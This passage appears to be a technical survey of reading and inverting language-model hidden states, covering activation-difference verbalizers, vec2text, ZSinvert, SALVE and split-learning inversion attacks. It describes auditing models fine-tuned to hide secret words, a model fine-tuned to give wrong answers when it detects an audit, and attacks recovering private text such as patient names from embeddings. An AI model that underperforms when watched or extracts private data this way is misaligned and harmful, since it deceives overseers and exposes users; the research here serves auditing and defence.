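Fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states, and subtracting the original model's state from the fine-tuned one's isolates the change:

Δ = h(x; fine-tuned) − h(x; original)

Both states come from the same text at the same position, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of what they have in common. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave such differences to the published autoencoders for four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. These autoencoders had trained only on whole activations.

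The verbalizer rescales every input to a fixed length. A difference is often much shorter than an activation, so without rescaling it might be too small to decode. But rescaling also removes the difference's original length, so the description doesn't indicate how much fine-tuning changed the state. An auditor has to measure that separately.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested arithmetic on single words. For the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen", they computed the vector for king plus woman minus man and checked whether the verbalizer's description included "queen". Across about 30,000 analogies, 80 to 87 percent of descriptions included the right word, depending on the model, and almost none included the subtracted word. The analogy's third word alone can suggest the answer, as "Baghdad" suggests "Iraq". In analogies where it never did, the descriptions still included the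 right word 77 to 82 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that the verbalizer can read combinations of activations, but it is a weaker test of pure differences. Suppose each word's state is a common component m plus something specific to the word. Then

(m + king) + (m + woman) − (m + man) = m + king + woman − man

One copy of m remains, so the result still resembles an ordinary activation. In Δ, m cancels.

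The second test did use pure differences. Each of the four original models had 20 versions, each fine-tuned to conceal a different secret word. The user prompts were neutral requests, such as writing a joke or planning a party. The descriptions named the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. The best positions were usually in the system prompt and the formatting tokens before the user's message. The states there don't depend on the user's message, so an auditor doesn't need to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour.

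Some of these successes were spurious. Blasi Núñez and colleagues checked how often each model's descriptions mentioned the other models' secrets, and found that the verbalizer mentioned "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly all the models. Its mention of "book" for the model whose secret is "book" is therefore weak evidence that it recovered the secret.

The verbalizer did less well at identifying broader changes. Three versions of Qwen2.5-7B had learned harmful behaviour from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. An AI agent used the output of different methods to guess what the fine-tuning had done, and received a grade from 1 to 5:

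| Evidence given to the agent | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, which combines several readouts with steering | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle, a decoder trained to answer questions | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoder | 2.67 |
| Conversations with both models, without activations | 1.80 |

The autoencoder's descriptions tend to begin with the format of a text, such as a blog article, and mention the subject only briefly. The agent treated the recurring format as the main finding.

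Training on differences can help. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued the reinforcement learning with analogies and differences from six of the secret-word models, adding a reward for naming the right word. On seven models kept out of training, Qwen's descriptions then named the secret 36 percent of the time, up from 9 percent. They rarely named another model's secret, so the verbalizer hadn't just learned to list nouns. But the descriptions also became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate of naming the secret rose only from 6 to 10 percent.

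### Injected concepts and averaged activations

Researchers can test a verbalizer on a direction with a known meaning by adding it to a model's activations. Bazzani and Mossing did this with 58 concepts. They made each direction from 64 pairs of passages and added it to the layer-12 states of Qwen3-8B at every position as the model processed ordinary web documents. They usually scaled the added vector to the median length of that layer's hidden states. Qwen3-8B then computed its later layers, and the verbalizer described one of the resulting states. A language model judged whether the description had shifted towards the concept.

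They left out xylophones because adding that direction didn't make Qwen talk about xylophones. Without this check, they might have attributed a failure to the verbalizer when the direction itself didn't represent the intended concept.

The standard verbalizer was trained on layer 24, yet it named the concept more reliably when given a state from layer 12 or 18. Part of the signal had apparently changed or faded by layer 24. A version that received layers 8 to 35 together did better, although the injection at layer 12 favours a method that uses early layers. A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims about the text made descriptions more accurate but less sensitive to injected concepts. This reward may discourage the verbalizer from mentioning an injected concept, because the concept isn't in the text.

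Each of these targets is a whole activation with the direction added. They test whether a verbalizer detects an unusual addition, and they are easier inputs than the direction alone.

Averages of activations are another kind of target that no single text position produced. Averaging over w neighbouring positions gives

t = (1/w) × Σ h/‖h‖

Averaging activations over w positions shrinks a feature present at only one of them to 1/w of its strength, while a feature present at all of them keeps its full strength. Unrelated content shrinks to about 1/√w if it is independent at each position. With w = 256, the isolated feature falls to 1/256 and the unrelated content to 1/16, so relative to that content the isolated feature becomes 16 times weaker and the feature present throughout becomes 16 times stronger. This matches the earlier result that averaging hides a secret word but helps to detect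 an invented passage. Neighbouring tokens have related content, so the real effects are probably smaller.

Averages also lie outside the training data of an ordinary verbalizer. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained one with averages over 4, 16, 64 or 256 positions in a quarter of its examples. This training improved its recovery of secret words and injected concepts from wide averages, and left its performance about the same on most single-position tests. Unlike a direction, an average comes from a particular passage, so a reader can compare the description with that passage.

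### Testing what a direction means

A search returns text with a measured activation. The measurement is reliable, but the reader has to work out which part of the text caused the activation. A decoder such as *SAEVerbalizer* returns an interpretation without a measurement. The MAEM decoder of De Schamphelaere and colleagues falls between the two because it writes text whose activation anyone can measure.

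After a search produces text, the next step is to state a pattern in it and test that pattern on new text. If someone thinks a neuron activates on examples, they can write passages with and without examples, matched for subject and length, and compare the activations. They should also look at moderate activations. In Thompson and colleagues' study, the "example" neuron activated above 5 almost only on phrases related to examples, but many unrelated prompts activated it up to 5. Someone who saw only the prompts with the highest activations would have missed this.

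A decoder's description needs the same test, with passages based on that description. The decoder's training can't provide the evidence, because agreement with Neuronpedia compares one interpretation with another, and a natural language autoencoder's reconstructor can learn to use false descriptions. For a difference between two models, the control is a set of descriptions from other fine-tuned models, which is how the problem with "book" was found.

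These tests show which inputs activate a direction, but the direction may affect the model's behaviour in ways those inputs don't suggest. The encoder and decoder directions of a sparse-autoencoder feature can differ, so a search using one and a verbalizer given the other could disagree without either being wrong. To test the effect, researchers can add the direction to the model's activations, check whether behaviour changes as the description predicts, and compare the result with the effect of adding a random direction of the same length.

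Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) ran such a causal test in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. To turn a phrase such as "black hole" into a vector, they placed it in a fixed prompt before an unrelated sentence about Paris, subtracted the usual values from the hidden states over that sentence, and averaged the results. To check whether the vector kept the phrase's identity, they split 500 single-token words into two tokens each and tried to match the resulting vectors to the original words. The right word ranked first in at least 98 percent of cases. For the causal test, they replaced one concept's vector with another's inside a model, and the model's answers shifted towards those associated with the new concept.

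The same procedure could help test a decoder's description of a direction. If the decoder output "black hole", a researcher could build a vector for that phrase and compare it with the direction. However, Gong and colleagues worked with short concepts, and one vector might not represent a long description as well.

Search can also connect a direction to behaviour. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers when its input suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO failed to find the trigger when it searched for text that made wrong answers more likely. The researchers then trained a linear probe on examples of the trigger and used the probe's direction as the target. The resulting texts made the model give wrong answers nearly every time. The probe needed examples of the trigger, so this method wouldn't help an auditor who had none. But the wrong answers were evidence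 about the direction that didn't depend on the projection EPO had maximized.

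## Using a trained decoder to start or guide search

A trained decoder quickly writes a partly correct text but doesn't check it. A search checks every text it tries, but most are far from the answer. In a hybrid method, a learned model can supply the search's starting text, rank the candidates that the search tests, or use the residual to revise a guess.

### Starting an optimization from a learned guess

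By 2016, image researchers were starting searches from a trained network's guess. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a vector into a picture, and GAN inversion means finding the vector that reproduces a given picture. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the same choice between training and search. An encoder that predicts the vector directly is fast but can lose details, such as the identity of a face. Optimizing the vector for each picture reproduces it more faithfully but takes much longer. The result also depends heavily on the starting vector, and trying enough random starts can be impractically slow. Several methods therefore start the optimization from an encoder's guess. One of them also uses the encoder during the optimization, penalizing vectors that the encoder can't recover from the pictures they generate.

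The success of learned starting points for images is only weak evidence that they help with text. A GAN's input is continuous, so a search can move from a nearly correct vector to the right one in small steps. Text is discrete, and changing even one token can move the activation a long way.

*Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tried the idea on the hidden states of language models. The paper studied split learning, in which a customer fine-tunes a company's model on private text without sharing it. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the customer runs the first two and last two of the 32 layers, and the company runs the 28 in between. The company therefore receives a hidden state for every token, as well as gradients. The gradients carry more information about the text because the model is learning to predict each next token in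 that text.

Their attack, BiSR, first uses a trained inverter to estimate the input from the hidden states. It then improves the estimate by optimization, using both the hidden states and the gradients. The company doesn't have the customer's current weights, so both stages rely on the public ones. This is possible because fine-tuning leaves most of the relevant features unchanged.

According to *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the inverter's guidance keeps the optimization out of poor local minima, and BiSR is much more accurate than attacks that use only hidden states or only gradients. We can't tell from that comparison how much the learned starting point helps, because BiSR also uses both hidden states and gradients.

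Słowikowski and Majewski compared three starting points for their position-by-position search on GPT-2. Starting from a random token's embedding or from zeros worked about equally well, and both beat a random Gaussian vector. The starting point therefore matters, but none of these three used information about the target. No published work appears to have tested a decoder's output as the starting text for a search from a single last-token state.

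### Correcting a guess repeatedly

The best evidence for a hybrid on single-vector targets comes from text embeddings. In vec2text, the inverter's first guess goes to a corrector, which receives four things:

- the target embedding t
- the guess's own embedding, h(x̂)
- the difference between them, t − h(x̂)
- the tokens of the guess

A small network turns each of the three embeddings into 16 vectors, which the corrector takes as input. The corrector then generates a complete new text. Vec2text embeds that text and repeats the process.

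To train the corrector, Morris and colleagues embedded the inverter's guesses for the training texts and taught the corrector to write the true text from each guess. Although they trained it to make only one correction, it can improve the same text repeatedly. The training guesses varied widely in how close they were to the true texts, so a partly corrected guess still resembles guesses the corrector saw in training.

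The strongest version keeps b guesses at once, where b is the search width. At each step, it generates b corrections of each guess, embeds them all and keeps the b closest to the target. The table shows results for 32-token Wikipedia passages and the GTR-base embedding model.

| Method | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter's first guess | 67 | 0.0% |
| Closest of several inverter guesses | 67 | 1.0% |
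| 1 correction | 80 | 0.0% |
| 20 corrections | 96 | 40.2% |
| 50 corrections | 97 | 40.6% |
| 50 corrections, keeping several guesses | 99 | 92.0% |

Taking more guesses from the inverter and choosing the closest hardly helped, so the gain doesn't come just from testing more texts. Repeatedly correcting a single guess barely improved it between 20 and 50 corrections. By then, about one token per passage was still wrong, and keeping several guesses instead of one fixed most of these errors.

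The corrector depends on feedback from the embedding model. In a separate test, 50 corrections raised exact match from 1.5 to 52.0 percent. A corrector trained without the guess's embedding reached only 4.2 percent.

The starting text, by contrast, made almost no difference. After 20 corrections, exact match was 51.6 percent starting from the inverter's guess, 50.0 percent from random tokens and 52.0 percent from an unrelated sentence about a motorcycle. The corrector has the target embedding, so it can replace a bad guess with a new one. A search that changes one token at a time can't do that, so it may depend much more on a good start.

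Correction also helps with unfamiliar text. Morris and colleagues applied the version of vec2text trained on Wikipedia to 32-token excerpts from hospital notes that contained invented patient names. The inverter alone recovered 10.8 percent of full names and no excerpts exactly. With correction, which re-encodes each guess and uses the result to revise it, vec2text recovered 89.2 percent of full names and 26 percent of excerpts exactly.

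These results may not carry over to last-token hidden states. When vec2text reconstructed text from embeddings, outputs more similar to the target embedding tended to have more of the wording right. This similarity helps the corrector even when a guess still has several errors. Nobody has shown that similarity between last-token states is equally useful.

### Letting a language model choose the candidates

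With a hidden state for every position, a search can confirm one token at a time, and a language model can suggest which token to try next. Thomas and colleagues used the model under attack to rank the whole vocabulary by probability, given the tokens recovered so far. This reduced the average number of trials per position from half the vocabulary, about 64,000 for Llama 3.1, to about 100. Together with reusing stored results for earlier tokens, it cut the time to recover a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

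SIPIT, which uses gradients to choose candidates, needed 269 trials per position on a model of the same size, and each trial took three passes instead of one. The tests used different prompts, but ranking by probability appears to take less compute on ordinary prose. Ranking should help little on random strings, where the true token could be anywhere in the ranking. SIPIT's gradient also works on random strings because it is computed from the target.

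The ranking also caused most of the search's rare errors. The language model sometimes ranked a wrong token with a similar state above the true one when the text had an unexpected line break or hyphen, or an accidental repetition such as "the price price was high".

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, used a language model in a similar way for single embeddings. Their method, ZSinvert, needs no decoder trained for the particular embedding model:

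1. Prompt a language model to tell a story.
2. Extend each of the 30 best partial texts with each of its 30 most likely next tokens, which gives 900 candidates.
3. Embed the candidates, keep the 30 closest to the target, and repeat until the text is long enough.
4. Prompt the language model for a sentence similar to the best text so far, and search again.
5. Give the results to a correction model, and use its output in the next prompt.

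The correction model learned the search's typical errors from 400 documents. It doesn't receive the target embedding. The table shows its effect on 32-token web passages, with cosine similarity multiplied by 100.

| Embedding model | F1 before | F1 after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 31.8 | 54.4 | 93.7 | 87.4 |
| GTE-Qwen | 23.0 | 50.4 | 90.3 | 80.8 |
| Contriever | 59.0 | 59.5 | 89.7 | 81.4 |
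| GTE | 38.1 | 52.9 | 97.2 | 94.4 |

For every embedding model, the correction recovered more of the true words but moved the text's embedding further from the target. The true text would have a similarity of 100, so the search had not found it. Among wrong texts, the one with the closest embedding was not necessarily the closest in wording.

One likely reason is that the search compares unfinished texts with an embedding of the whole passage. A correct opening may score worse than a string that includes all the important words early. For an email about St. Lucie County, printing and a picture making money, ZSinvert produced a text beginning "Congratulations St Lucie printing". The same difficulty prevents a search from confirming tokens one by one when it has only a last-token state.

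Zhang and colleagues say that ZSinvert needs many fewer queries to the embedding model than vec2text, but its total is lower only for up to about 40 targets. If each pass writes 32 tokens, ZSinvert embeds about 28,000 partial texts per pass, or about 250,000 per target over the nine passes they used. Vec2text needs at most a few thousand queries per target, plus about ten million for training if we count the guesses used to train the corrector.

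ZSinvert has an advantage over vec2text when the embeddings are noisy. It remained effective with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, a level that reduced vec2text's BLEU to 13 percent of its original value.

### Changing the decoder's input

A search can also change a decoder's input instead of editing its output. Ye, Hu and colleagues did this in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* with Inv2A, which recovers a hidden prompt from a model's reply. A trained encoder converts the reply into vectors, and the original language model, with its weights frozen, turns those vectors into a prompt.

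An optional search follows when the recovered prompt doesn't make the observed reply probable enough. The language model paraphrases the reply, Inv2A recovers a prompt from each paraphrase, and the search keeps the paraphrase whose prompt makes the original reply most probable. The table shows the effect of one and two rounds.

| Method | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inv2A alone | 35.20 | 59.95 | 6.65% |
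| With one round of search | 35.97 | 60.77 | 7.05% |
| With two rounds of search | 36.06 | 60.90 | 7.05% |

The gain is small partly because only about 15 percent of cases triggered the search. If all the improvement came from those cases, their exact-match rate rose by about 2.7 percentage points. A bigger problem is that the check missed most of the wrong prompts. More than 93 percent of the initial prompts were wrong, so even if every triggered case was among them, at least 78 percent of all prompts were wrong and still passed. Many different prompts can make the same reply likely, so this check can't confirm the exact wording.

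SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, optimizes the decoder's input directly. Its target is a dataset of 10,000 of the number sequences described earlier, which reflect a hidden system prompt about loving an animal. The method has three stages:

1. Put 128 adjustable vectors, called a soft prompt, where the system prompt's token embeddings would go. Use gradient descent to make the model predict the dataset as well as possible.
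2. Leave the soft prompt in place and ask the model to state its system prompt.
3. Build the answer sentence by sentence. In each round, sample 16 continuations of each of the four best partial answers, test all 64 as ordinary text prompts on 256 examples from the dataset, and keep the four with the lowest loss.

SALVE uses the model itself as the decoder, so it needs no training pairs, but it has to optimize a new soft prompt for each dataset. The next table lists SALVE and related methods alongside the token searches described earlier. The last column shows how often a model given the recovered prompt named the animal as its favourite.

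| Prompt | Loss | Runs that named the animal | Animal named as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prompt | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| SALVE, choosing among complete answers | 0.441 | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |

LARGO, an earlier method, also has the model describe a soft prompt, but it uses that description to start another round of optimization. Its loss was almost the same as GBDA's, but its outputs named the animal in seven runs, while GBDA's never did. Having the model write the candidates therefore made the results more informative even when it barely lowered the loss.

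OPRO shows a language model examples from the dataset and the scores of earlier attempts, then asks it to propose prompts. These prompts were fluent but generic, and they predicted the data worse than an empty prompt, so fluency alone wasn't enough. SALVE's candidates instead come from a soft prompt that already contains information about the target.

The sentence-by-sentence search helped little here. Sampling complete answers and keeping the best one named the animal as often as the search did when both methods scored the same number of candidates. In harder tests, the search found more interpretable prompts.

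SALVE's success doesn't show that the same method would work on activations. One could adjust a soft prompt until it reproduced a target hidden state, then ask the model to describe the prompt. But the prompt's 128 free vectors could probably match one target vector in many ways, including some unrelated to the original text. The ten thousand responses SALVE uses constrain the soft prompt much more than one vector does.

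Hu and colleagues also tested SALVE on data from a model steered towards an animal by adding a direction to its activations. SALVE was much less reliable in this test. In about a third of all runs, it tried a prompt that named the animal but selected another with a lower loss. Probably no text prompt reproduces the steered model exactly, so the prompt with the lowest loss may not be the most informative.

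### Repairing a 20-token guess

A decoder's guess could save some of the search. For example, if a decoder gets each of 20 tokens right with probability 0.9 and its errors are independent, about 12 percent of the texts (0.9^20) are exactly right, and the average text has two errors. Real errors often aren't independent, because a decoder writes each token after its own earlier ones.

If the target has a hidden state for every position, a hybrid can repair the guess as follows:

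1. Run the guess through the model and compare its states with the target states from left to right.
2. At the first mismatch, search the vocabulary for the token that reproduces the target state.
3. Insert that token in place of the wrong one, run the text again and continue from there.

The hybrid needs to search only about two positions. At SIPIT's average of 1.4 seconds per position on GPT-2, this takes about 2.8 seconds, compared with 28 seconds for all 20 positions. Running the decoder and rechecking the text adds a little time. With an exact copy of the model and no noise, the hybrid recovers every text exactly, not just 12 percent of them.

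The average of two errors per text doesn't depend on the errors being independent. If they cluster, more texts have no errors and the others have more. The time could still differ from 2.8 seconds, because the tokens that the decoder gets wrong may be easier or harder than average for the search.

With a single last-token state, re-encoding shows that the guess is wrong but not where. A search that tests every possible replacement has to cover the following numbers of candidates with GPT-2's vocabulary:

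| Wrong tokens in the guess | Share of guesses | Candidates with that many changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.0 million |
| 2 | 29% | 4.8 × 10^11 |
| 3 | 19% | 1.4 × 10^17 |
| 4 or more | 13% | More than 10^22 |

If two tokens are wrong, there are 190 possible pairs of positions, each with 50,256² possible pairs of replacement tokens. At 10,000 candidates per second, testing every single-token change would take under two minutes, while testing every two-token change would take about 18 months.

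If correcting either error alone reduces the residual, the search can fix one and then the other, with about two million trials in total. It needs to test pairs of changes only in the worst case, when each single correction leaves a larger residual than some wrong alternative.

### Conditions for a gain

How close the decoder's guess has to be depends on whether the search can locate the errors. Suppose a text has n tokens, the decoder gets a share q of them right, and searching one position takes s seconds. With a state for every position, the hybrid takes about

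c_decode + c_check + n(1 − q)s

seconds, compared with ns for search alone. It saves time whenever nqs is larger than c_decode + c_check. Even a decoder that gets only 30 percent of tokens right could save nearly 30 percent of a slow search, since each correct token saves the search at one position.

With a single vector, the guess has to be much closer. A search that can test a million candidates would repair most guesses that contain one error, raising exact match in the example from 12 to about 39 percent. Without a guess to start from, the same search would cover almost none of the 10^94 possible texts. But Rep2Text's token F1 on 16-token passages was only about 50, which suggests that roughly half the tokens were wrong. There are about 10^45 ways to replace eight of 16 tokens with others from Llama 3's vocabulary, so a search starting from such a guess couldn't test them all.

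The decoder's own probabilities might help locate errors. In the earlier birthplace example, the decoder wrote "London" on weak evidence but gave it a probability of 55 percent. If both errors in a 20-token guess were among the five least certain positions, and the true tokens were among the decoder's 100 best alternatives at each, the search would need to test only 100,000 pairs of replacement tokens.

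A gradient search could also hold the other 15 tokens fixed and solve for those five. SODA found 94.7 percent of random five-token inputs within 10,000 steps, but it worked from logits, and the inputs had no fixed text around them. Both approaches fail if the decoder is confident about a wrong token.

The true text also has to score best on the check, as it does on the residual when the search uses an exact copy of the model and a clean target. Noise or changed weights make this less certain, but a search that tests real tokens can still succeed despite some noise. In *Hidden No More* (2025), the published version of their work, Thomas and colleagues report that their attack remains effective against various noise-based defences.

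A learned start matters most when the number of trials is limited. Given enough trials, SIPIT recovers every prompt from clean states, so a decoder can save time but not improve accuracy. But if the search has to stop after 128 trials per position, it may miss many tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, where SIPIT needed an average of 269. A decoder that put the true token first would let the search find it within the limit.

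### When a hybrid does worse

A search that only replaces tokens can't insert a sentence that the decoder left out. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and the decoder omits the 18 tokens at positions 41 to 58. The rest of its output is correct, but everything after position 40 is in the wrong place, so the search would have to recover up to 60 positions although only 18 tokens are missing.

With a state for every position, the search could instead insert tokens and keep testing whether the decoder's next unused token fits, so it would have to search at only the 18 missing positions. With a single vector, it would need to find all 18 tokens and where to insert them at once. Vec2text's corrector can change a text's length because it rewrites the whole text, and SALVE can add entire sentences. Methods like these suit this kind of error better than GCG or SODA, which keep the length fixed.

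A fluent but wrong guess can also mislead a search. If a decoder replaces "Rob James" with "Mark Jones", correcting only the first name or only the surname might increase the residual. A search that accepts only improvements would then keep the wrong name.

Starting from the decoder's choice can also slow a search over mixtures of tokens, because the gradient on a token's weight is proportional to that token's share of the mixture. If the decoder's choice starts with 99 percent, every other token's share is 100 times smaller than with equal weights, so when the decoder is wrong, the true token's weight may change very slowly. Optimizers such as Adam partly compensate by rescaling small gradients. Starting from the decoder's full probabilities, or running some searches from other starting points, would reduce the risk.

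A guide does more damage by removing candidates than by reordering them. ZSinvert considers only the 30 most likely next tokens, so it can't choose a rare name outside that list, however well the name matches the target. The guarantee that Nikolaou and colleagues proved for SIPIT holds for any order of trials, so a hybrid could try the decoder's token first at each position and still recover the text exactly from clean states. If the decoder were wrong every time, this would add only one trial per position and the time to run the decoder.

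Training is harder to justify when search is already fast and exact. In the 20-token example, a decoder that takes half a second to run would save about 25 seconds per target. Training it for 48 GPU-hours would save time overall only after about 7,000 targets, by the earlier break-even formula. Someone with 100 GPT-2 prompts could recover them all with SIPIT in about 47 minutes. For ordinary prose, ranking candidates with the original model also speeds up the search without any training.
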